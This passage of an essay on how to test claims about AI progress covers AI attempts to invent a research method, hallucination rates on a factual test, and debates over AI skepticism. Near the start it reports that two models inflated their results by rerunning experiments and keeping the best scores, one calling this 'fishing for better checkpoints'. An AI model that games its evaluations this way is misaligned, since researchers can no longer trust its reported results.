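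Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's method would score 51.5. On a generous reading Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and the 15 per cent figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, according to Owen (2026), the full report behind the summary.

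Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that this was done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance moves a method's score by about a point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. In the example above, a useless method could seem to achieve 15 per cent of SDPO's gain that way. Owen and Bye excluded gains from reruns.

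Newer models did better, but they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its training data probably included, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1, whose training data also seemed to include the paper, tried to rebuild the method but gave up. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper.

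These later attempts make the first result harder to interpret. If a model cannot carry out a method with the instructions in front of it, its failure without them may come from poor execution rather than a lack of ideas. A fair repeat would need:

- several new methods instead of one, all unpublished or too recent for the models' training data;
- the best models available at the time;
- a second set of attempts in which the models get the papers, to separate execution from invention;
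- a fixed number of runs, with the researchers doing the final scoring;
- human teams with the same time, computing and starting point.

A comparison with human teams matters because SDPO is a published success, and failed ideas are rarely published. If two out of ten good human teams matched a method like SDPO, a model that did so in one out of five attempts would have the same success rate.

A model that did this across several unseen methods would refute the claim that AI cannot invent research methods. The October result about Sol and Fable 5 would still be true. Epoch could make a fair concession by announcing, as it did for the board game, that its conclusion no longer described the best models. Anyone who had cited the test as proof that language models can never invent a method would have to concede more, because that claim would be false.

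An AI that fails to invent a method can still speed up research by writing the code and running the experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Enthusiasts who expect it soon should be ready to say what they would conclude if newer models kept failing fair repeats of Epoch's test.

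### Do models still guess when they do not know?

In its AA-Omniscience test, Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and lets them decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it does not answer correctly, including those it declines. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

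| Model | Company | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The first row means that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it answered 59 per cent wrongly and declined the rest. A skeptic could easily misquote this as "the best AI is wrong 59 per cent of the time". Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59 per cent, it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines 16. A user who trusts its answers is then misled by 24 of 84, or 29 per cent. A model that answers only 50 correctly but has a rate of 4 per cent gets 2 wrong and declines 48, so 2 of its 52 answers, or about 4 per cent, mislead the user.

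Enthusiasts can misuse the figures too. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero but be useless, so a low rate is impressive only in a model with wide knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra has wide knowledge, as it ranked second for accuracy on the same test. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to combine wide knowledge with a low rate, because it had the best overall score on AA-Omniscience in October. Google had released it only to selected users by then, so most people were using models that guessed far more.

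One company's model guesses on 4 per cent of the questions it misses and another's on 59, so the claim that leading models still guess is true of some and nearly false of others. The stronger claim, that language models cannot avoid guessing, looks doubtful. How developers train a model seems to matter a great deal. Progress is not steady, though. In September independent testers found far fewer hallucinations in GPT-6 Astra, according to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but the model's successor still guessed on most of the questions it missed.

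Someone could refute the weaker claim by showing that all widely used models had hallucination rates below, say, 2 per cent on new questions, while still answering as many correctly as before. A skeptic who had blamed the method should concede as soon as one widely used model did this. Gary Marcus's forecast about hallucination in 2024 will remain correct whatever the rates are in 2027. An enthusiast who expected each new model to guess less should concede that higher general scores have not guaranteed this.

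### Williams on responsible skepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams tried in November to say what a skeptic can still reasonably believe. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, this will quickly produce machines far more capable than any person, and those machines will transform the world soon afterwards. Each part combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go.

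Williams favours what he calls responsible AI skepticism. Responsible skeptics doubt the superintelligence perspective but accept that AI is improving rapidly. They do not dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, deny what AI can do or "is clearly on track" to do, or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. They also do not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce.

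His first argument for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he admits that skeptics have a poor record of predicting AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

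Williams, himself a skeptic, knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective. He thinks responsible skeptics therefore have to allow that it might be right, and that societies should take that possibility into account when they make decisions. He also thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that change will be slower, more uneven and more gradual than the enthusiasts expect, not that the enthusiasts are wrong about its direction.

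The skeptic's half of this is hard to test without dates. If an enthusiast expects superintelligence in 2028 and it arrives in 2031, a skeptic who said "slower" was right, but the enthusiast was right about nearly everything that mattered. "Directionally correct" is an equally lenient standard for enthusiasts. Simon was directionally correct about chess but thirty years early, and progress in the right direction can still fall far short of the goal. "Clearly on track" has a similar problem, because the two sides often disagree about whether AI is on track.

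Committed skeptics reject the middle ground. In August, three months before Williams's essay, Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney called it "untenable" to recognize the harms of AI while making room for its "responsible" use. *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney 2026) is about using the technology, not forecasts, so it only partly answers Williams.

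Bender (2026) gives a fuller answer in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and match photographs of faces. She considers treating them as one thing part of the sales pitch. If she is right, a reader of Williams should ask which technologies are moving in the enthusiasts' direction, since progress in chess programs is not evidence of progress in translation. Williams asks skeptics not to assume that machines could never reproduce human abilities, but Bender also calls it an unfounded assumption that computers can learn or be intelligent.

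Her point about the word is good against anyone who adds up the successes of unrelated programs. It has less force now that one language model can do what once took many separate programs. Her point about computability is logically fair, because nobody has proved that a computer can do everything a mind does. But machines have now done many of the things people cited as examples of learning and intelligence, so the enthusiasts' assumption has much more support than it had when John McCarthy and his colleagues made it in the 1950s.

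Bender and Muldowney make another objection that does not depend on what machines can do. They argue that people's needs are real, but this does not make AI a beneficial or effective way to meet them, or one worth its costs. A chatbot could give excellent health advice and still not be worth its costs to the people who bear them. Skeptics who mean this can say so without also claiming that the chatbot's advice is bad, since a better chatbot could make that claim false.
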